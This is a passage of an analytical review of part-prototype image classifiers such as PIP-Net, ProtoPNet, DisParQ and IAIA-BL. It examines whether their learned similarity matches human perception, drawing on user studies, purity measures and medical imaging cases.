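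To prevent this, PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without labels. Its prototypes are output channels of the backbone instead of stored vectors. At each position of the grid, the channels' values add up to 1, so each value is like the probability that the patch belongs to that prototype. Training makes two altered versions of a photograph and compares the values at corresponding positions. If the values are z′ in one version and z″ in the other, the alignment loss for the patch is

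loss = −log(z′ · z″)

The table shows the results for an invented network with only three prototypes.

| Values in the first version | Values in the second version | Dot product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.815 | 0.20 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.093 | 2.38 |

The loss is highest when the two versions of a patch belong to different prototypes. It is also fairly high in the second row, although the two sets of values are identical, because the patch doesn't clearly belong to any prototype. The loss reaches zero only when both versions belong entirely to the same prototype. A network could reach zero by assigning every patch of every photograph to a single prototype, so a second loss penalises prototypes that appear nowhere in a batch of images. After ten rounds of this training, training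 continues for another 60 rounds with the species labels added.

The alterations determine what counts as the same, and Nauta and colleagues chose ones after which people would still consider the two pictures similar. Human judgment therefore influences the method through this choice, but no participants rated the results.

This choice may explain why PIP-Net lost so much accuracy when the hues changed. The alterations used in its training come from TrivialAugment, a standard collection that includes rotation and changes in brightness and contrast, but not in hue. Training therefore did little to make PIP-Net keep the same prototype when a blue head becomes green. But in Schlinge and colleagues' tests, its prototypes were the most stable under mild changes, many of which were of kinds used in its training.

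Adding hue changes to the training would probably make PIP-Net more robust, but it could also widen the similarity gap, because the network would learn to treat blue and green heads as the same and a birdwatcher would not. Compression is easier to handle because people have no reason to care about the file format. Hoffmann and colleagues reduced its effect by compressing training photographs at random. Designers have to decide which differences should matter, and that choice may differ between cars and birds.

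Nauta and colleagues tested the result using the part locations marked in the bird photographs. For each prototype, they took the ten highest-scoring patches and measured purity, the share of these patches that contained the same part of the bird.

| Network and backbone | Purity, training photographs |
|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet | 0.13 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet | 0.44 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet, before training with labels | 0.29 |
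| PIP-Net, ResNet | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt, before training with labels | 0.61 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 0.92 |

Much of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.92 comes from the newer backbone, so it isn't strong evidence for the alignment loss. With a ResNet, PIP-Net reached 0.63. Before training with labels, when the alignment loss had the most influence, the ResNet version's prototypes were less pure than ProtoPNet's. PIP-Net also uses a finer grid, with 28 by 28 positions for a ResNet, which could make it easier to isolate a single part. A fairer test would train the same network with and without the alignment loss.

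High purity doesn't guarantee that patches look alike, because a yellow head and a black head count as the same part. Low purity can also be harmless. Nauta and colleagues mention prototypes that respond to anything bright blue, which a person could easily understand even though the patches show wings, heads and tails. Such a prototype would fail if the hue changed, whatever its purity.

### Several patches for one prototype

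In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue that one patch is too little to convey a concept. Their method, ProtoConcepts, changes the network so that several training patches illustrate each prototype. If the patches and the test image share a shade of blue but little else, a user can infer that the prototype stands for that colour. The method works with a range of existing prototype networks and achieves comparable accuracy.

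Showing several patches fits the way these networks calculate similarity. A single patch represents only one point in the latent space, while several sample the area around it, so the user can see which properties vary there and which stay the same.

How much users learn from the patches depends on how different the patches are. Suppose half of the patches that could illustrate the prototype share a property that is irrelevant to the network. The chance that four further patches all share it is 0.5 to the power of 4, or about 6%, so the user will usually see that the property can vary. If the patches all come from one species and 95% share the property, the chance is about 81%. Five patches showing heads of the same species would still leave the user unsure whether the colour, the beak or the plumage mattered.

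Pach and colleagues similarly object that more patches don't solve the problem, because each still contains several visual features. The criticism is fair when all the patches resemble one another in many ways. But more patches can help, as they did when matches from other species made the catbird prototype easier to understand.

User results for ProtoConcepts are encouraging but don't test this explanation. *ProDG* lists 62% accuracy for people who used ProtoConcepts' explanations of bird photographs, significantly better than guessing. That accuracy measures whether an explanation leads users to the right answer, which they could reach without knowing which property the patches share.

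Several patches can also reveal a bad prototype. A single patch would have hidden the inconsistencies that participants noticed in Michalski and colleagues' study.

### Separating a part from its appearance

*DisParQ* (October 2026) introduces a network that records which part a patch shows separately from what the part looks like. This separation addresses variation within a part, such as the differences between dogs' noses. Storing a different prototype for every kind of nose would split one concept into many, while ignoring the differences would lose information.

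DisParQ assigns every position in an image to exactly one of 1,024 prototypes and uses at most 16 of them per image. A separate code, called an attribute, describes how each region differs from its prototype. A yellow head and a black head could therefore share a prototype but have different attributes. The network learns this without labels, from the features of the general-purpose network DINOv2. A simple classifier trained on its output recognises 89.4% of the birds in CUB-200-2011, compared with 90.4% for DINOv2's own features.

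In one study, 120 people compared DisParQ's prototypes with those of PIP-Net and CFM, a network whose concepts come from a model of images and text. In one task, participants saw the patches that activated a prototype most strongly and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the patches showed the same visual feature. DisParQ's prototypes received significantly higher ratings than those of both other networks overall and on birds. On cars, their ratings were significantly higher than CFM's but not PIP-Net's. On PartImageNet, a more varied collection of animals and objects, all three networks' prototypes received similarly low ratings.

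In the other task, participants chose which of four marked regions in a new image matched the prototype, or answered "none of the above".

| Images | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Cars | 72.9% | 63.6% | 56.7% |
| PartImageNet | 69.3% | 53.2% | 48.6% |

On birds, DisParQ's prototypes seemed more consistent to people than PIP-Net's, but people were hardly better at predicting where DisParQ's would match. This resembles the mismatch between confidence and understanding that Colin and colleagues found for DINOv2's features. A high consistency rating may therefore partly reflect how coherent a set of patches looks, even when people don't know what the network would match next.

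The ratings also cover only about 21 prototypes per network, seven of them from birds, because each participant rated seven prototypes per network and 40 people rated each set of seven. The reported tests compare participants' average scores, so they give good evidence that other people would judge these prototypes the same way, but weaker evidence about prototypes nobody saw. Participants saw the patches without the attribute codes, so the study doesn't show whether the separate description of appearance helps anyone.

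### Measuring likeness with another network

In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) aim to select prototypes that look like the input image. Their network stores 2,000 whole training images as prototypes and displays the three that contribute most to its internal description of a new image. It has to use this description both to classify the image and to reconstruct it. Kim and Ha reason that reconstruction requires visual detail that a classifier could ignore, so the selected prototypes should look more like the input.

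Kim and Ha measured similarity with LPIPS and DISTS, which compare images using features from another network. They write that human judgments would be ideal and list the lack of a user study as a limitation. The new network improved on ProtoPFormer, another prototype network, by an average of 17% across five datasets, but by much less on birds. The table shows the LPIPS distances, where lower values mean greater similarity.

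| Network | Distance, strongest prototype | Distance, top three prototypes | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engram Memory Network | 0.644 | 0.655 | 68.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 0.677 | 0.680 | 50.5% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.679 | 0.681 | 22.4% |
| ProtoViT | 0.682 | 0.687 | 74.1% |

The new network's distance is about 5% lower than ProtoPFormer's. Even this comparison may overstate the new network's advantage, because ProtoPNet normally classifies 75% to 80% of cropped bird photographs correctly, and a version that gets only 22% right is unlikely to have learned good prototypes.

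The experiments also give little support to the idea about reconstruction. When Kim and Ha removed the reconstruction loss from training on CIFAR-10, the LPIPS distance hardly changed, from 0.540 to 0.539. An earlier training stage had included reconstruction, though, so its effect may have remained. Removing the two losses that control how the network spreads its choices across prototypes raised the distance to 0.582. Increasing the number of stored images from 200 to 5,000 lowered the distance from 0.575 to 0.534, probably because a larger collection is more likely to contain a similar picture.

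LPIPS compares images position by position, so it isn't well suited to part prototypes. Two photographs can contain nearly identical bird heads and still be far apart in LPIPS if one bird faces left and the other right. *ProDG* (May 2026) counts a high LPIPS distance as a success, because its method is meant to produce varied pictures of each concept. For birds, the pictures of one concept were between 0.61 and 0.63 apart on average. The Engram network's inputs were only slightly farther from their closest prototypes, yet that distance can be read as a lack of likeness.

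### Generated pictures as prototypes

ProDG assumes that a patch cut from a photograph contains too much irrelevant detail, so it uses an image generator to make a new picture for each feature of an existing classifier. First it rotates the classifier's latent space so that individual channels correspond more closely to separate visual features. Then it adjusts the generator's input to produce pictures in which the chosen channel has high purity. A channel's purity is its activation divided by the length of the whole feature vector at the same position. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so its second channel has a purity of 0.8. The final layer reverses the rotation, so the classifier's predictions don't change.

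High purity means that the picture activates one channel strongly compared with the others, but some of the picture's visible properties may not contribute to that activation. If the generator produces a picture of a whole tortoise to activate a channel for the pattern of its shell, the viewer still has to guess which part of the picture matters.

The main results of the user study come from tasks other than the similarity ratings. When participants were asked to choose the explanation that matched an ImageNet photograph, they were right 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% and 59% for two methods that use real patches. Each participant judged only three ImageNet photographs and three bird photographs.

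Participants also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the classifier's decision. ProDG had the best average rank at 1.85, followed by InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. The paper describes the difference between ProDG and InfoDisent as significant and the larger difference between ProDG and EPIC as not significant. This can't be right if the same threshold applies to every pair. The wording is probably reversed, which would mean that ProDG's lead over EPIC is significant and its lead over InfoDisent is not.

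### What a good result would leave open

These studies measure several kinds of clarity, but a network could do well on each measure and still have a similarity gap.

| Measure | Applied to | How a network could do well despite a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Purity of parts | PIP-Net | It matches heads with heads, but because of compression artifacts |
| Prediction of the decision | LucidPPN | Its matches look poor, but those for the other species look worse |
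| Consistency ratings | DisParQ | The patches share a visible feature that the network doesn't use |
| Finding the matching region | DisParQ, PIP-Net | People recognise the part without knowing why it matched |
| LPIPS and DISTS | Engram Memory Network | Strong and weak matches look equally similar |
| Choice of explanation | ProDG | The pictures suggest the right answer for reasons the classifier doesn't use |

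None of the published results compares individual similarity scores with people's ratings of the same matches. The Engram results come closest. For all four networks on birds, the strongest prototype was more like the input than the top three were on average, but the differences were tiny, and another neural network measured the likeness.

LucidPPN would allow a more precise test than earlier networks do of whether prototype similarity matches what people see. Participants could rate the same pairs of patches twice, once for colour and once for shape and texture together, and researchers could compare each rating with LucidPPN's corresponding score. If only the colour scores agreed with people's ratings, the remaining mismatch would lie in shape, texture or both, which LucidPPN doesn't score separately.

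## What the gap means for the claim of transparency

Even an exact measurement of the similarity gap wouldn't settle whether prototype networks are transparent, because that also depends on what people need from an explanation. For Hoffmann and colleagues, an interpretable system describes its decisions simply and in terms that mean something to the user. They conclude that the two-way condition is necessary, because a match explains nothing to someone who finds the patches alike for different reasons and can't read the feature vectors. A list of 128 unlabelled numbers is indeed meaningless to a user, but the claim that the network and the user must find the patches alike for the same reasons is more doubtful.

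### Do people need to see the same likeness?

People can make sense of a similarity judgment they disagree with if they know what it depends on. Suppose a birdwatcher who can't tell red from green says that a red speckled patch of plumage looks like a green speckled one. A friend with normal colour vision would disagree. But if the friend knows about the colour blindness, they can understand the comparison and even guess which patches the birdwatcher would match next.

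In 2020, Nauta and colleagues explained the network's similarity for the catbird prototype without changing it, and reported that the match didn't depend on hue. Someone who knows this can understand why a patch of another colour scored high, even if it still looks different from the prototype. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' condition, the match is still a failure even with this explanation.

Full agreement with human perception could even be a disadvantage. Hoffmann and colleagues mention that people may want to learn about a disease from a network's decisions. Doctors could not learn about a sign they had overlooked from a network that matched only what they already see as similar. The explanation has to be accurate, even if the likeness wasn't obvious to them beforehand.

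The condition therefore seems too strict. It also doesn't guarantee understanding, since a person and a network can agree on how similar two white pelicans are for different reasons. A better requirement might be that people can learn what each prototype responds to well enough to predict its scores.

A person can learn to disregard hue, but can't easily learn to judge barely visible compression artifacts. Knowing that a prototype depends on such artifacts would be a good reason to reject the network, but it wouldn't help anyone follow the matches by eye.

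The prototype also has to respond to the same thing each time. Nauta and colleagues designed PIP-Net's prototypes to do this, but Michalski and colleagues found that some of them are inconsistent. Someone who had seen such a prototype match only heads would be surprised when it matched a wing.

Having many prototypes also makes a network harder to understand. At one minute per prototype, a person would need more than 33 hours to learn ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes. Networks with fewer prototypes make the task realistic. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on ankle X-rays that used only 29 prototypes, with an average of 2.5 per image, though it classified just 77.3% of the images correctly.

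To test whether people learn what a prototype responds to, researchers could show them example matches and importance scores, then ask which of two altered patches will score higher. People correctly predicted 96% of ProtoPNet's answers, but this is not evidence of such learning because they saw the similarity scores.

### Which steps anyone can inspect

Rudin, Chen and colleagues, who developed ProtoPNet, defend such networks on other grounds. Their paper *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. These constraints differ from field to field, and on this definition interpretability is a matter of degree. The paper also distinguishes fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones. It generally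 favors fully interpretable models for tables of data. For photographs, it recommends networks that let people see some of the intermediate steps, including networks that compare new cases with old ones.

ProtoPNet can be only partially interpretable in this sense. The table separates what anyone with access to the network can check from what needs further tests.

| Step | Open to inspection | Not evident without further tests |
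|---|---|---|
| Photograph to feature vectors | Every weight and every number | What the numbers mean visually |
| Vectors to similarity scores | The distance and the formula | Which visual properties made the distance small |
| Choice of the best match | Which of the 49 positions scored highest | Which pixels influenced that position's vector |
| Projection | Which training patch supplied the prototype | Which properties of the patch matter |
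| Scores to species | Every score, weight and total | Nothing |

The parts a user can inspect are exact, so the user can trace an error to a particular match. For example, suppose a network gives the wrong warbler species 31.0 points and the right one 29.5. If a prototype that shows only leaves contributed 2.4 points to the wrong species and none to the right one, the totals without it are 28.6 and 29.5, so the leaves decided the answer. A heatmap from a separate explanation method doesn't allow this subtraction, because it doesn't show the terms that the classifier added up.

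Some members of the same group applied the idea to mammograms (breast X-rays). In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built a version of ProtoPNet that classifies the edge of a breast mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct or spiculated (with spikes, which often indicate cancer). They argue that its explanation is guaranteed to match the model's reasoning. The guarantee covers the scores and the sum, but not the reason a viewer infers from two pictures.

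One example shows how useful the display can be. The network labelled a spiculated mass as circumscribed, and its explanation highlighted only the smooth part of the edge. A radiologist could see from this that the match was reasonable for that part and that the network had missed the spikes.

Rudin and colleagues also argue that interpretable models let people decide whether to trust them, and that people may decide not to. This contradicts the common assumption that such models necessarily create trust. An odd match is therefore a useful warning. Barnett and colleagues designed their system so that it could alert a radiologist to faulty reasoning when the prediction appears, before anyone is harmed.

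This defence requires less than the two-way condition: when the network relies on a bad reason, the match must usually look wrong to the person who checks it.

### How often people notice a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues tested something close to this in the agreement task of *HIVE*, where participants judged whether a single prediction was correct. The study included ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, as well as GradCAM and BagNet, which highlight the important areas of a photograph without showing prototypes.

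| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes or has just heard. The evidence of this bias is weak for ProtoPNet and much clearer for GradCAM. ProtoPNet's acceptance rate of 53.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and with 50 participants its 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 64%. The study also had no comparison group without explanations, because participants who saw neither the species' names nor an explanation would have had nothing to judge by.

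Whatever the psychological cause, the display did a poor job of alerting participants to wrong predictions. If a ProtoPNet is right about 80% of all photographs and users react as these participants did, 85% of the predictions they accept will be correct, but so will 70% of those they reject. Checking the matches therefore provides some information, and ProtoPNet did best of the four methods, but a user who overruled the network after every rejection would usually be overruling a correct answer.

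The participants valued the explanations anyway. On average across the methods, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one. They rated their understanding of the methods lower after learning how they had done on the study's task.

### Why a plausible match is harder to question

A viewer who sees a head prototype matched to a stomach has an obvious reason to ask what went wrong. If the prototype matches another head of the same species, the viewer can immediately see several shared properties and has little reason to look further, even though prototype ambiguity means the network may have used none of them.

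A match that looks sensible can reveal little about which feature a prototype depends on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prototype is equally likely to depend on the shape of the head or on compression artifacts. The training photographs of the species it represents share both, so most matches will look sensible either way, perhaps 95% of them if the network uses shape and 90% if it uses the artifacts. A sensible match then raises the probability that the network uses shape from 50% to only 51%. An odd match lowers it to 33%, but odd matches are rare.

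This is close to what happened in the JPEG experiment. Baniecki and Biecek argue that people reading prototype explanations always confirm matches visually in this way, even when the prototypes are ordinary birds. They add that a manipulated prototype may be hard to detect when the display shows only small patches, since a dark patch could come from a bird's wing or a car door.

The warning therefore works best for mistakes that are visible and out of place, such as a match to leaves, and poorly when the bad reason is invisible or always occurs with a good one.

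### Mammograms and skin lesions

Medical images are harder to check by eye than photos of birds, and even specialists disagree about them. In earlier studies that Barnett and colleagues cite, radiologists' agreement about the edges of breast masses ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A requirement that matches look similar "to a person" would therefore give different results for different radiologists.

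Barnett and colleagues first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on their mammograms. It seemed to work well, but some of its prototypes for spiculated edges showed healthy tissue, and the network used similarity to that tissue to classify masses as spiculated or not. To correct this, they had a radiologist mark the relevant areas on 30 images and added a penalty for prototypes that responded outside those areas.

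The penalty greatly changed where the prototypes matched. In the ordinary ProtoPNet, on average 51% of the most strongly highlighted pixels lay inside the mass, compared with 94% in IAIA-BL. The ordinary ProtoPNet did about as well as two heatmap methods applied to a standard network (45% and 53%). It still classified the edges well, scoring 0.91 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.95 for IAIA-BL. Its score therefore did not reveal the problem, which the researchers found by examining where the prototypes matched. This supports their claim that such networks are easier to debug.

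The 94% may overstate the improvement, though. Barnett and colleagues measured it on the enlarged similarity map, and the penalty had trained the network to keep maps of this kind inside the marked area. A feature vector at a position inside the mass can still contain information from the tissue around it. A prototype that responds to the right part of the edge could also depend on the edge's brightness instead of its spikes.

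Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) examined prototypes more systematically in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*. They trained ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++, another network based on ProtoPNet, on a public collection of 3,103 mammograms with marked abnormalities. They counted a prototype as relevant if at least one of its ten best-matching training patches contained the centre of an abnormality. Only 36% of ProtoPNet's prototypes, 30% of BRAIxProtoPNet++'s and 28% of PIP-Net's met this standard. Others showed normal tissue, the chest muscle, the edge of the picture or the black background.

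The standard was also lenient, because a prototype unrelated to abnormalities could easily meet it by chance. Each patch measured 130 by 130 pixels in an image of 1,536 by 768, or about 1.4% of the area. If each image has one abnormality, at least one of ten randomly placed patches would contain the centre of an abnormality about 13% of the time. If the patches fell only on the breast, and the breast filled a third of the image, the chance would rise to about 35%.

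Healthy tissue can be evidence that a scan is benign, so a prototype that shows it isn't always a mistake. A black background is not such evidence, but Pathak and colleagues found that prototypes showing background and edges still had weights in the final layer. The calculation in their ProtoPNet is open to inspection, but a radiologist who wanted to check it would have nearly 400 matches to review for a single image, because an average of 314 prototypes counted for a diagnosis and 84 against it. The study compared the prototypes with existing annotations, and no clinicians rated the matches.

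The skin lesion case is more favourable to the defence. In the public collection that Nauta and colleagues used, about half the images of benign lesions contain coloured calibration patches, and none of the malignant ones do. A network can therefore identify many benign images without examining the skin. *This looks like what?* illustrates prototypes that PIP-Net learned for these patches. People without medical training can see that a coloured patch is a bad reason for a diagnosis. The network classified 94.1% of the test images correctly but recognised only 67.0% of the malignant lesions, so overall accuracy was again a poor guide.

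The prototypes also exposed problems in hospital data. One responded to text in the corner of hip X-rays, and another to casts and splints on ankles. The images with casts and splints came from follow-up visits, which the hospital should have excluded. A trauma surgeon helped compare other prototypes with medical knowledge, and most, but not all, of the parts of the images they matched were medically relevant.

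PIP-Net's users can switch off a prototype they object to. This removes its contribution to the class score, but other prototypes may respond to the same clue less visibly, as they did in Gautam and colleagues' experiment with stop signs. A doctor who switches off the prototypes for the coloured patches should therefore also test the network on images without the patches.

### Where the 2025 survey places the problem

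*This looks like what?* reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype networks published between 2019 and 2025. It names the quality and number of prototypes as the main problem, ahead of weaknesses in training and evaluation, limited use beyond fine-grained image recognition, and safety in practice. Quality includes both whether a prototype is relevant and understandable and whether its matches make sense to people. The similarity gap is therefore only part of the main problem.

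The survey cites *HIVE* as having revealed a clear misalignment between similarity as the networks compute it and similarity as people see it, which is a stronger claim than the correlations in *HIVE* justify. But the survey's broader conclusion doesn't depend on those correlations. It is that these networks are not intrinsically interpretable in practice, because they learn their prototypes without guidance about what people understand.

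The survey's recommended remedies include similarity measures that agree better with human judgment, separate prototypes for colour, shape and texture, and controlled changes to the input. A measure fitted to human judgment would bring the network closer to the two-way condition, while controlled changes would help people learn what the network responds to without altering it. The survey also calls for artificial test images designed to expose failures, and for ways to let specialists add, remove or reweight prototypes.

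Progress on evaluation has been slow. Of the 53 papers, 45 introduce methods and only three are analyses. According to the survey, tests with experts on real tasks are widely considered the best way to assess explanations, but are rare because they take so much money and effort. Studies with ordinary participants are much cheaper. Kim and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and their ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, so paying 50 people cost roughly $136. They say the real obstacles are usually the time and skill needed to design the study, and they have published their materials for others to use.
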